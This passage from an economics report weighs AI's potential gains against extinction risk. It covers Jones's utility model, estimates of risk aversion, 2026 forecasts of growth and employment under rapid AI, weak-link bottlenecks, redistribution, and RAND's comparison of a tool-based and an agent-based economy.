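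Jones assumes that without AI consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. The discount rate minus the birth rate is also 1 per cent. With gamma at 2, and N and c both set to 1, the world without AI is worth:

7 / 0.02 − 1 / 0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the loss falls from 25 to about 8.3, and the total rises to 341.7. Infinite consumption removes the loss and gives 350. But if AI raises growth to 10 per cent and also halves the death rate, the first term becomes 7 / 0.015, or 466.7, and the total is about 458.

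Jones then asks what one-off chance of extinction would cancel each gain. An AI that leads to a world worth 341.7 is worth using only if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the risk has to be below 4.9 per cent. The other cases work the same way. Each entry in this table is the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
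|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At gamma 2, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 per cent growth does. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones says that 10 per cent growth would be "just as good as a singularity". That slightly overstates the case, since by the totals above 10 per cent growth provides two thirds of the gain from infinite consumption. The gain is smaller because people would wait decades to get rich.

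Halving the death rate does much more, because the limit on how good a year can be doesn't limit how many years a person lives. More consumption can only raise the value of a given year from 6 towards 7, while each additional year of life adds 6 or more. Jones describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both concern how long people are alive. Hall and Jones had used the same point in *The Value of Life and Health Spending* to explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer.

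But some of the gain from lower mortality comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die the population grows faster, and the total includes the extra people's utility. Someone who cares about how well each person's life goes, and not how many people there are, should give this part less weight. Jones also tries a version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that version, doubling life expectancy doubles both the population and total welfare, and would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

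The result also depends heavily on discounting. When Jones cuts the discount rate to slightly below the birth rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at gamma 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If deaths are also halved, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. An estimate of the reachable share that includes longer lives should therefore give its discount rate as prominently as its gamma.

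Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is well outside familiar conditions. But the same equation applies to any fall in the death rate, including the much smaller one that would follow from curing a common cancer. So health gains can add a lot to the familiar package even when income gains are close to the ceiling.

### What gamma is

Doubling income captures between 17 and 75 per cent of the value of the larger rise, depending on gamma. Researchers infer gamma from people's choices, and their estimates vary with the kind of choice they study.

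Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, examines how people change their working hours when their wages rise. A higher wage gives them a reason to work more, because each hour pays better, but also a reason to work less, because they need the money less. If extra money lost its value quickly, the second reason would be much stronger and people would cut their hours sharply after a raise, which they mostly don't. From 33 sets of estimates, Chetty gets an average gamma of 0.71, or 0.97 after making the largest allowance the evidence permits for the possibility that people need to consume more when they work more. For gamma to exceed 2, wage rises would have to reduce work more sharply than any of the studies found.

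Estimates for Britain are somewhat higher. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, combine evidence from income taxes, saving, consumer demand and insurance to reach an estimate of 1.5. Their range of uncertainty excludes 1, the value in British government guidance at the time. The Treasury's February 2026 discounting formula also used 1, since each extra percentage point of growth added one point to the discount rate.

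Saving behaviour can imply an even higher gamma. Havranek (2013) reviewed 2,735 estimates of how readily people move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Researchers had tended not to report negative or statistically insignificant results, which pushed up the published average. After correcting for this, Havranek puts the figure at 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own assets. In Jones's function, gamma is one divided by this number, so it would be between 2.5 and 3.3.

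Kaplow (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, found a conflict between the usual values of gamma and what people pay for safety. If money loses value quickly as people get richer, rich people should spend much more to avoid a small risk of death, because they barely miss the money. With Jones's function at gamma 2, someone 10 per cent richer than average would value a year of life 23 per cent more. But Kaplow cites estimates that imply a difference of only 5 or 6 per cent, which is hard to reconcile even with a gamma below 1. By contrast, according to Trammell in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, estimates for young American men from 1940 to 1980 imply that the value of a life rose faster than consumption over time, as a gamma above 1 would predict.

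These conflicts may mean that no single number describes all of people's choices. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* reports median values from 0.6 to 13.2, based on hypothetical choices about risk, timing, inequality and altruism, with the highest values for altruism and the lowest for timing. An estimate of AI's value involves both timing, since it compares poorer people now with richer people later, and inequality, since AI's gains will reach some people before others. Attitudes to risk matter when someone decides whether to gamble on the radical package. This is a reason to use more than one gamma in a single estimate, though doing so makes the result harder to follow.

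Repeating the whole calculation with several values is simpler. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 for their scenarios of AI and extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. For the reachable share, 1, 1.5 and 2 cover most of the evidence above, and the saving studies are a reason to add 3. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing because they imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. This is a moral objection rather than evidence about how people behave, but it's a fair reason to be suspicious of the low values when the gains are extreme.

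### Whether the curve holds for much richer societies

All this evidence comes from people at roughly today's incomes who make fairly small choices. Applying it to a 55-fold rise assumes that the curve keeps the same shape far beyond the data, which is the kind of assumption that can fail under extremal Goodhart. Suppose gamma is 2 until incomes double, and 1 after that. Studies of people with up to twice today's average income would find the same behaviour as if gamma were always 2. But the doubling would capture only 23 per cent of the value of the 55-fold rise, instead of 51 per cent.

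One reply is that some people are already far richer than that, and their lives suggest a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Trammell and Jones mention Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his wealth, and suggest that more spending might now do almost nothing for Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. These examples are helpful but limited evidence, because a billionaire can hire other people and has a rank that few share, and neither would be true of an average person in a society where everyone was 55 times richer.

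Rothschild's case also supports a different objection, that new goods can raise the ceiling. No amount of money could buy him an antibiotic, because nobody had invented one. Trammell's talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare* describes a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists might correctly find that utility approaches a ceiling as people get more horses, but that ceiling would apply only to horses. A middle-class person today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else.

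Trammell turns this into a model in which people divide their spending equally over a range of goods, and each good has its own ceiling. More income brings people closer to the overall ceiling, while a wider range of goods lifts it. Only goods that differ enough from existing ones count, so a bigger loaf of bread would make no difference. On Jones's scale, with gamma 2, the function becomes:

u = 7λ − λ² / c

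Here λ (lambda) is the range of goods relative to today's. If λ is 1, the formula reduces to Jones's. Suppose the radical package brings a 55-fold rise in income and a range of goods one tenth wider, so λ is 1.1. If doubled income comes with only today's goods, it captures 30 per cent of the gain, down from 51 per cent when λ is 1. If people with doubled income can also buy all the new goods, the share rises to 65 per cent. These percentages are new calculations with an invented λ. In this example, new goods always make the radical package more valuable, but they can raise or lower the reachable share, depending on whether people could have them in a society like today's.

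Jones has since taken up the objection as a co-author. Trammell and Jones try to measure how much utility has actually grown without assuming any fixed curve. What people will pay to avoid a risk of death depends on how good they expect the rest of their life to be, divided by how much a dollar is worth to them. Interest rates give an indication of how fast people expect a dollar to lose its value. Combining the two gives:

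Growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a life + discount rate − interest rate

In the main calculation for the United States from 1940 to 2024, the value of a life grew by 6.0 per cent a year, the discount rate was 1 per cent and the interest rate averaged 4.7 per cent. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Using a second series for the value of a life, it grew about fivefold. The usual method, which calculates utility from consumption using a fixed curve, gives roughly a doubling. If new goods have raised utility this much in the past, a calculation with a fixed ceiling could badly undervalue future growth.

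But the result depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method shows lifetime utility falling by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe. Even in the main calculation, utility grew only before 1980 and fell by 0.5 per cent a year afterwards. Trammell also lists other possible explanations for the earlier rise. People may have come to fear death more for reasons unrelated to how good life was, such as a loss of faith in heaven, or may have started to think their jobs were more dangerous. Trammell takes the finding as a little evidence for each explanation, including faster growth in utility.

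For now, Jones's fixed function is the better starting point, because its assumptions are simple enough for a reader to check and change. Anyone who uses it should also test a wider range of goods, first in the radical package alone and then in both packages. Whatever the choice of gamma or λ, the function gives $80,000 of wages and $80,000 of government transfers the same value, so it leaves out the loss of work, status or bargaining power. Someone who thinks those losses are serious has to subtract them from the radical package separately.

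## Estimate the income gains

Jones's function converts a rise in income into a gain in wellbeing, so using it requires an estimate of the rise. Forecasters usually state AI's effect as a yearly growth rate, and a small difference in that rate compounds into a large difference in income over a few decades.

### Turn a growth rate into a gain

To get from a growth rate to a gain, compound the forecast and the baseline over the same period and divide one by the other:

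Income relative to the baseline = ((1 + g) / (1 + b))^t

Here g is growth with AI, b is growth without it and t is the number of years. The table, calculated for this report, uses a 2 per cent baseline and 25 years.

| Growth a year | Income after 25 years (today = 1) | Income relative to the baseline | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.64 | 1.00 | None |
| 2.5% | 1.85 | 1.13 | 13% |
| 3.5% | 2.36 | 1.44 | 44% |
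| 10% | 10.83 | 6.60 | 560% |

At 3.5 per cent a year, income rises by 136 per cent in 25 years, but nearly half of that rise would have happened anyway. After ten years, income is only 16 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, so anyone discounting future benefits should count the gain in every year, not just the final one.

The baseline matters almost as much as the forecast. If growth without AI would be 1.7 per cent, the gain from growing at 3.5 per cent is 55 per cent instead of 44. Dividing a forecast of total GDP by a baseline for income per person also counts ordinary population growth as a gain from AI. Population growth cancels out if both figures are for total GDP and the population is the same with and without AI.

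The previous section used a doubling of income relative to the baseline as the familiar gain. Achieving that would take growth of about 4.9 per cent a year for 25 years, which few economists expect.

### The 2026 survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy both as they expected it to turn out and on the assumption that AI advances rapidly. Just over half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents explained their forecasts in writing.

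Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- *Slow.* AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- *Moderate.* AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
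- *Rapid.* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios did not specify how fast firms would adopt AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

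The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. The last column was calculated for this report. It uses Karger and colleagues' assumption that growth moves steadily from each group's forecast for the late 2020s to its forecast for the late 2040s, and compares the result with a 2 per cent baseline.

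| Group | Growth, as expected | Growth, rapid AI | Participation, as expected | Participation, rapid AI | Income gain by 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 41% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 83% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 57% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 62% |

These are modest growth forecasts for a world in which machines do most things better than people. Economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. No group's median was close to the 30 per cent growth that some researchers have discussed. But the typical economist was very uncertain, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in the rapid scenario.

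Only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes its 69 respondents as leading economists, but only two came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for bias if people with certain opinions were more willing to take part.

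The 14 per cent chance of rapid progress may already be out of date. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that betting markets recently expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved it within weeks. But the forecasts for the rapid scenario already assume very capable AI, so faster progress makes them more relevant and does not refute them. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how capable AI will become.

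### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives the most detailed account of why very capable AI might raise incomes slowly. It treats production as a chain of essential tasks. For example, a company that sells phones has to design, make, advertise and deliver them, and a brilliant design doesn't help if the phones are never delivered. *Weak links* are the tasks that stay slow or scarce and so limit total output.

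In the model, firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing on the day it switches. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks. Some of those tasks are part of research, so automation also brings new ideas, which improve the machines further.

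How much the weak links hold back output depends on σ (sigma), the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, and AI makes their output unlimited while everything else stays the same. Then:

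New GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 per cent. The gains are small because people would still need houses, meals and someone to look after their parents.

The same formula applies to all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer. If that work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, but there cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 per cent when σ is 0.2. The result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were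 0.75, automating a third of GDP would more than triple output.

These examples hold the set of automated tasks fixed, while the full model lets it grow. Jones and Tonetti run the model under two scenarios. In the first, automation continues at the pace seen across American business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere". The results have changed between versions, so the table compares the March 2026 draft with the newer slides from Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presented in May.

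| Result | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Automation continues as before: income above trend in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: income relative to trend in 2050 | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The slow scenario hardly changed, but the income figure in the fast one tripled in about a month. When growth feeds on itself, a small change in the assumptions greatly changes income a few decades later, so an estimate should not treat 23.5 as a measurement. The fast scenario's dates are also off. In its May version, growth is already 4.7 per cent in 2020, whereas the American economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025.

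The historical evidence behind the model also has a weakness, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth since then. With σ at 0.1, the estimated loss is 57 per cent, which is still large.

The weak-links view replaced an even more cautious one. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, because most of the tasks it could then help with were either of low value or too hard for it to do reliably. His estimate was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, but it has little bearing on AI that can finish several days' work on its own.

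### Whether the last tasks will hold out

The strongest disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about how long people will remain the weak links. They suggest that people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the building blocks of the model would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same way. In practice, people can get rich by removing a bottleneck, so researchers would concentrate on the bottlenecks. The model also treats AI research like any other research, which leaves out the possibility that AI improves itself. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than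 the human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes one model of this kind, in which Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

A blogger writing as Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. By 2040, the blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year, which would double incomes in under three years. Some weak links, such as energy, would still limit growth, but people would no longer do so. The blogger thinks Jones's model would produce similar growth if automation came that early, so the two disagree mainly about when it will come.

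Jones and Tonetti's data can't settle those dates because, according to Bayesian Investor, the series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of the work in question. The case for 30 per cent growth depends on one prediction about robots, for which rapid progress in mathematics and software is only indirect evidence. If by 2030 robots are caring for dementia patients overnight at a lower cost than nurses, the slow scenario will have lost most of its support.

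### Bottlenecks inside firms

Software is the best place to look for weak links now, because AI has improved further there than almost anywhere else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity much more than software releases. In their study of more than 100,000 developers, autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 per cent, adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. MIT Sloan reports that more new apps appeared in app stores from early 2025, without a matching rise in downloads. Even if developers removed every delay in releasing software, users would still have limited time to try it.

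*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates from these data an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the values Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. This supports the weak-links view, but only for firms that still have most of their old procedures. Firms with ten years to reorganise might find ways to replace human effort that they can't find in one year.

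Mollick hears the same from executives in several industries, who say that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but that their companies have not, and that these teams clash with the departments they bypass. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck 2026) similarly reports that most companies have bought AI tools without working out what to do next. These are impressions from conversations and could exaggerate both the gains and the trouble, though they fit the software data.

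Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, conclude that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they ask whether regulators could make trials faster. Many bottlenecks therefore delay familiar gains without removing them from the reachable share, because clearing them takes the kind of reform that the narrow line already includes. Slow change also gives workers time to move between jobs, which helps a large rise in income fit within familiar conditions.

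### Where growth stops fitting a society of wage earners

Familiar conditions include a labour market in which most adults can support themselves by working. The share of adults in work and workers' share of income are better guides to when that ends than a growth rate, which can't show it alone. China grew at close to 10 per cent a year for three decades while hundreds of millions of people moved into paid work, though largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

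The survey's participation and unemployment forecasts together give a rough employment rate. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55 per cent participation and 6 per cent unemployment in 2050, so about 52 per cent of adults would be in work, compared with about 60 per cent today. AI experts expect 54 per cent participation and 8 per cent unemployment, so just under half of adults would be in work.

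Part of this fall is unrelated to AI. Economists expect participation to drop to about 59 per cent even in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing, and retired people living on pensions are part of the society we know. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI in the economists' rapid scenario. Participation was also below 60 per cent in the 1960s, but many of the women outside the labour force then lived on a husband's wage, whereas a household in which no one can find work has no wage to live on.

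Economists also expect labour's share of income to fall, from about 55 per cent of American output in 2025 to 50 per cent in 2050 on their general forecast, or 45 per cent with rapid AI. AI experts expect 40 per cent in 2050 with rapid AI. Most people could still live on wages in any of these cases, since a smaller share of a much larger economy can be more money.

The boundary of familiar conditions seems to lie near the AI experts' forecast, at around 5 per cent growth a year for a generation. Growth of 3.5 per cent has precedents, since the American economy averaged about 4 per cent from 1951 to 1973. At 5.3 per cent, about half of adults would be out of work or retired, and no country as rich as the United States has grown that fast for a generation.

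Jones and Tonetti's model suggests the boundary could be higher. If people keep some essential tasks for ever, those tasks become so scarce relative to everything else that nearly all income eventually goes to the people doing them. If people keep 5 per cent of tasks and output from the rest is unlimited, their formula implies an economy about 3.6 times as large when σ is 0.3, and people still earn their living. They would have to move into the remaining jobs, and economists expect care and service workers to rise from 46 to 57 per cent of the labour force in the rapid scenario. But if machines eventually take over every task, labour's share of income falls to zero. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same in these cases for about 75 years, so no one could tell from early growth figures which was coming.

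The table sorts the main forecasts, using a 2 per cent baseline throughout.

| Forecast | Income gain | Work and wages | Within familiar conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, as expected | 13% after 25 years | 58% participation | Yes |
| Jones and Tonetti, automation continues as before | 15% by 2060 | Labour's share roughly stable | Yes |
| Economists, rapid AI | 41% by 2050 | 55% participation | Yes, with reform |
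| AI experts, rapid AI | 83% by 2050 | 54% participation | Disputable |
| 10% growth for 25 years | 560% | Machines have probably taken over most tasks | Not on the narrow line, disputable on the broad one |
| Bayesian Investor | Far higher | Robots do general labour | Not on the narrow line, disputable on the broad one |

A reasonable central estimate of the income gain from the familiar package is 41 per cent, with a low case of 13 per cent and a high case of 83 per cent. The central gain is only 7 per cent of the extra income from a radical package with 10 per cent growth, but about a third of the extra utility if gamma is 2.

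### Whether taxes and transfers could spread the gain

All these gains are averages, and most households might receive much less. Economists expect median household income in 2050, after inflation, to be $93,175 in their general forecast and $100,000 with rapid AI. Median income is therefore only 7 per cent higher with rapid AI, although GDP is 25 per cent higher.

Karger and colleagues calculate that economists' forecasts imply a GDP of $43.7 trillion in 2050 on their general view and $54.7 trillion with rapid AI. Applying the labour share forecast for each case to these totals gives workers about a quarter of the extra $11 trillion and the owners of capital about three quarters. Respondents forecast each quantity separately, so the medians may not be exactly consistent. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of American wealth, a level last reached in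 1939. They forecast that average life satisfaction with rapid AI will be 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly below the 6.7 of 2024.

In the economists' rapid scenario, existing kinds of tax and transfer could spread much of the gain. New transfers of about 5 per cent of GDP a year, roughly what the United States now spends on Social Security, would raise the combined share of wages and those transfers from 45 back to 50 per cent of output. The survey also included a question about a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which would cost about $3.2 trillion a year for 270 million adults, or 11 per cent of today's GDP. If the number of adults stayed the same, it would cost about 5 per cent of GDP in an economy 2.3 times as large.

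People may not choose to do this. Only 37 per cent of the economists supported the basic income, compared with 48 per cent of the public. The economists expected it to lower participation by 2 percentage points. They strongly preferred retraining, at 72 per cent, though several doubted that it could keep up with rapid automation. Governments would also need a different tax base, because most now depend heavily on taxing wages. Taxing capital instead is harder when its owners can move it abroad.

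Transfers would be even easier to fund in the radical case. After 25 years of 10 per cent growth, about 8 per cent of GDP would replace every wage that workers would have earned on the baseline path. Jones makes the more general point that if AI changes everything, there would be an enormous amount to redistribute. But the arrangement would still be unfamiliar. People who can now leave an employer they dislike or go on strike would instead depend on legislators continuing to vote for the transfers, in an economy that no longer needed their work.

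Even the familiar gain would be hard to share between countries. Almost all of these forecasts are for the United States, where many of the largest AI companies pay tax. Congress could tax their profits to raise pensions in Ohio, but no existing system would send a comparable share to Nigeria or Bangladesh, where extra income would do the most good.

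## Compare an economy of AI tools with an economy of AI agents

The forecasts in the previous section describe what AI might add to incomes, but none compares an economy that restricts AI with one that doesn't. The closest published comparison is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation. It models two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In *Tool World*, AI only assists people. In *Agent World*, AI works autonomously and does any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many copies as they can afford. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's.

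Sytsma chose these worlds as extremes, and real firms already use something in between. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of add-ons that connect AI agents to other software. Over 16 months, add-ons that let an agent change something, rather than only look things up, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. About 90 per cent of downloads were for software development. A policy that created Tool World today would have to take agents away from programmers who already use them.

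### How the model works

The two worlds produce output in different ways:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

Y is GDP, K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. ω (omega) is the number of workers that one agent can replace. If there were one agent for every person, and each agent did one person's work, Agent World would produce 57 per cent more than Tool World from the same buildings, machines and technology. With ten such agents for every person, it would produce almost five times as much as Tool World.

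AI doesn't appear in the Tool World equation. Tools raise A by helping researchers find new ideas, but they don't directly help an accountant or a nurse. This choice keeps Tool World's growth low from the start.

In Agent World, computing power becomes labour. Each year the economy spends a share of GDP on computing hardware, which gets 15 per cent cheaper a year until it costs 1 per cent of its 2025 price. Each unit of hardware supports a certain number of agents. After a takeoff year, falling prices also increase that number:

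Agents = computing × agents per unit in 2025 × (price in 2025 / price now)^η

If the price of computing has fallen to a quarter of its 2025 level and η (eta) is 1, each unit supports four times as many agents as it did then. If η is 0.1, it supports only 15 per cent more. Sytsma calls this self-replication, although agents in the equation multiply because computing gets cheaper, not because they build each other.

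Technology improves through research:

New ideas in a year = constant × R × A^0.45

If the level of technology, A, doubles while research effort, R, stays the same, researchers produce 37 per cent more ideas a year, but the growth rate of technology falls by about a third. Growth therefore slows unless research effort keeps rising. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers plus a boost from AI. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, so R can grow with the supply of computing.

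Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different random combination. These are the main ranges:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Computing needed for one agent at 2025 prices | 100 to 100,000 petaflop-days |
| Workers that one agent replaces in production | 1 to 10 |
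| Researchers that one agent replaces | 1 to 20 |
| Boost that AI tools give a human researcher | 10% to 90% |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| η | 0.1 to 1 |

A petaflop-day is the amount of computing done in one day at a million billion calculations per second. Sytsma calls the ranges for agents' abilities and computing needs highly speculative, and the ranges for the takeoff year and η pure speculation.

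### What the simulations found

| World | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. In some runs the gap exceeds 10 points. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster, because computing is scarce and the agents are barely better than people.

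A few explosive runs pull the average GDP ratio, 3.55, well above the typical one. If Agent World grows at its median rate of 4.6 per cent and Tool World at 2 per cent, the ratio after 20 years is 1.65, a figure calculated here from Sytsma's growth rates. Most runs probably don't reach 3.55, so it is a poor estimate of the likely gap.

Growth is explosive mostly in runs where AI takes over research. When agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, growth in 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, according to RAND's summary. Elsewhere the study gives the difference as more than 15 or more than 30 points. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World's advantage is small.

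Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the benefits. The simulations don't really test this, because no run sets the agents' share of research by policy. Agents do a large share of the research when computing is cheap and plentiful, and under those conditions they also do much of the work in offices and factories. A country that automated its laboratories but kept people in most other jobs might do much better or worse than these runs suggest.

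### Which assumptions matter most

To rank the assumptions, Sytsma trained a set of regression trees to predict the growth advantage from each run's inputs. A regression tree splits the runs into groups based on conditions such as whether investment in computing exceeded 5 per cent of GDP. Sytsma then shuffled the values of one assumption at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents that a unit of computing supports mattered most, but the share of GDP invested in computing and the agents' skill at research also mattered a great deal.

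The range for the top assumption may be too pessimistic about AI, depending on η. Sytsma estimates the computing power of a human brain at one petaflop, so a brain working 2,087 hours a year uses about 87 petaflop-days. At 2025 prices, the most efficient agent in the simulations needs 100 petaflop-days and the least efficient needs 100,000. By 2045, the price of computing has fallen by about 96 per cent. If η is 1, each petaflop-day then supports about 26 times as many agents, so the most efficient agent needs about 4 petaflop-days. If η is 0.1, that agent still needs about 72, not much less than the brain's 87.

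The trees can rank only the assumptions that vary between runs. In every run, an agent is a perfect substitute for a human worker, so growth can't be held back by tasks that need people. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if work required both agents and people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives one reason to expect this limit, arguing that agents will be able to do far more work than people have time to check, so growth will be limited by human verification. Agent World also assumes that developers have worked out how to make agents safe, whereas *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that we can't be sure what such agents are optimising.

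Evidence about research could narrow the range. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, proposes watching whether research output starts to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. In May 2026, Shenk saw no clear increase in American patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. Shenk adds that AI may not have sped up research much yet, or the effect may take years to show up in such data.

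### RAND's opportunity cost

Sytsma estimates how much Tool World's unmodelled advantages, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth to offset the cost of choosing it. For the whole period to 2045, the amount is between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP. The low figure, about $32 trillion for the United States, is for a decision-maker who strongly dislikes risk.

This is surprisingly little for an economy that ends up 3.55 times as large. Much of the reason is that the gap opens mostly in the later years, and Sytsma discounts future output by 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents today, compared with 50 cents at the British Treasury's former rate of 3.5 per cent. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, Sytsma's estimate of the cost rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

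Sytsma uses the same kind of utility function as Jones but applies it to each run's total discounted output, so gamma measures how much the decision-maker dislikes variation between runs. It doesn't directly reduce the value of a dollar in 2045 to account for people being richer by then. RAND's opportunity cost is therefore a risk-adjusted sum of output, not an estimate of how much better people's lives would be.

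In a related calculation, bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60 per cent of GDP. Sytsma infers from this that delaying agents by more than roughly two years would cost more than the low-end threshold of 1.2 years' GDP. But the method moves the entire economy forward by a year, including growth unrelated to agents. For an economy growing at an ordinary 2 per cent, the same method gives a value of about 20 per cent of GDP. Subtracting this would raise the delay needed to reach the threshold from about two years to about three.

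### Why this isn't the reachable share

Tool World restricts AI systems rather than outcomes. Such a restriction can rule out familiar benefits while allowing unfamiliar ways of life. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a July 2026 podcast interview, describe a proposal for a deliberate AI slowdown under which only 8 per cent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

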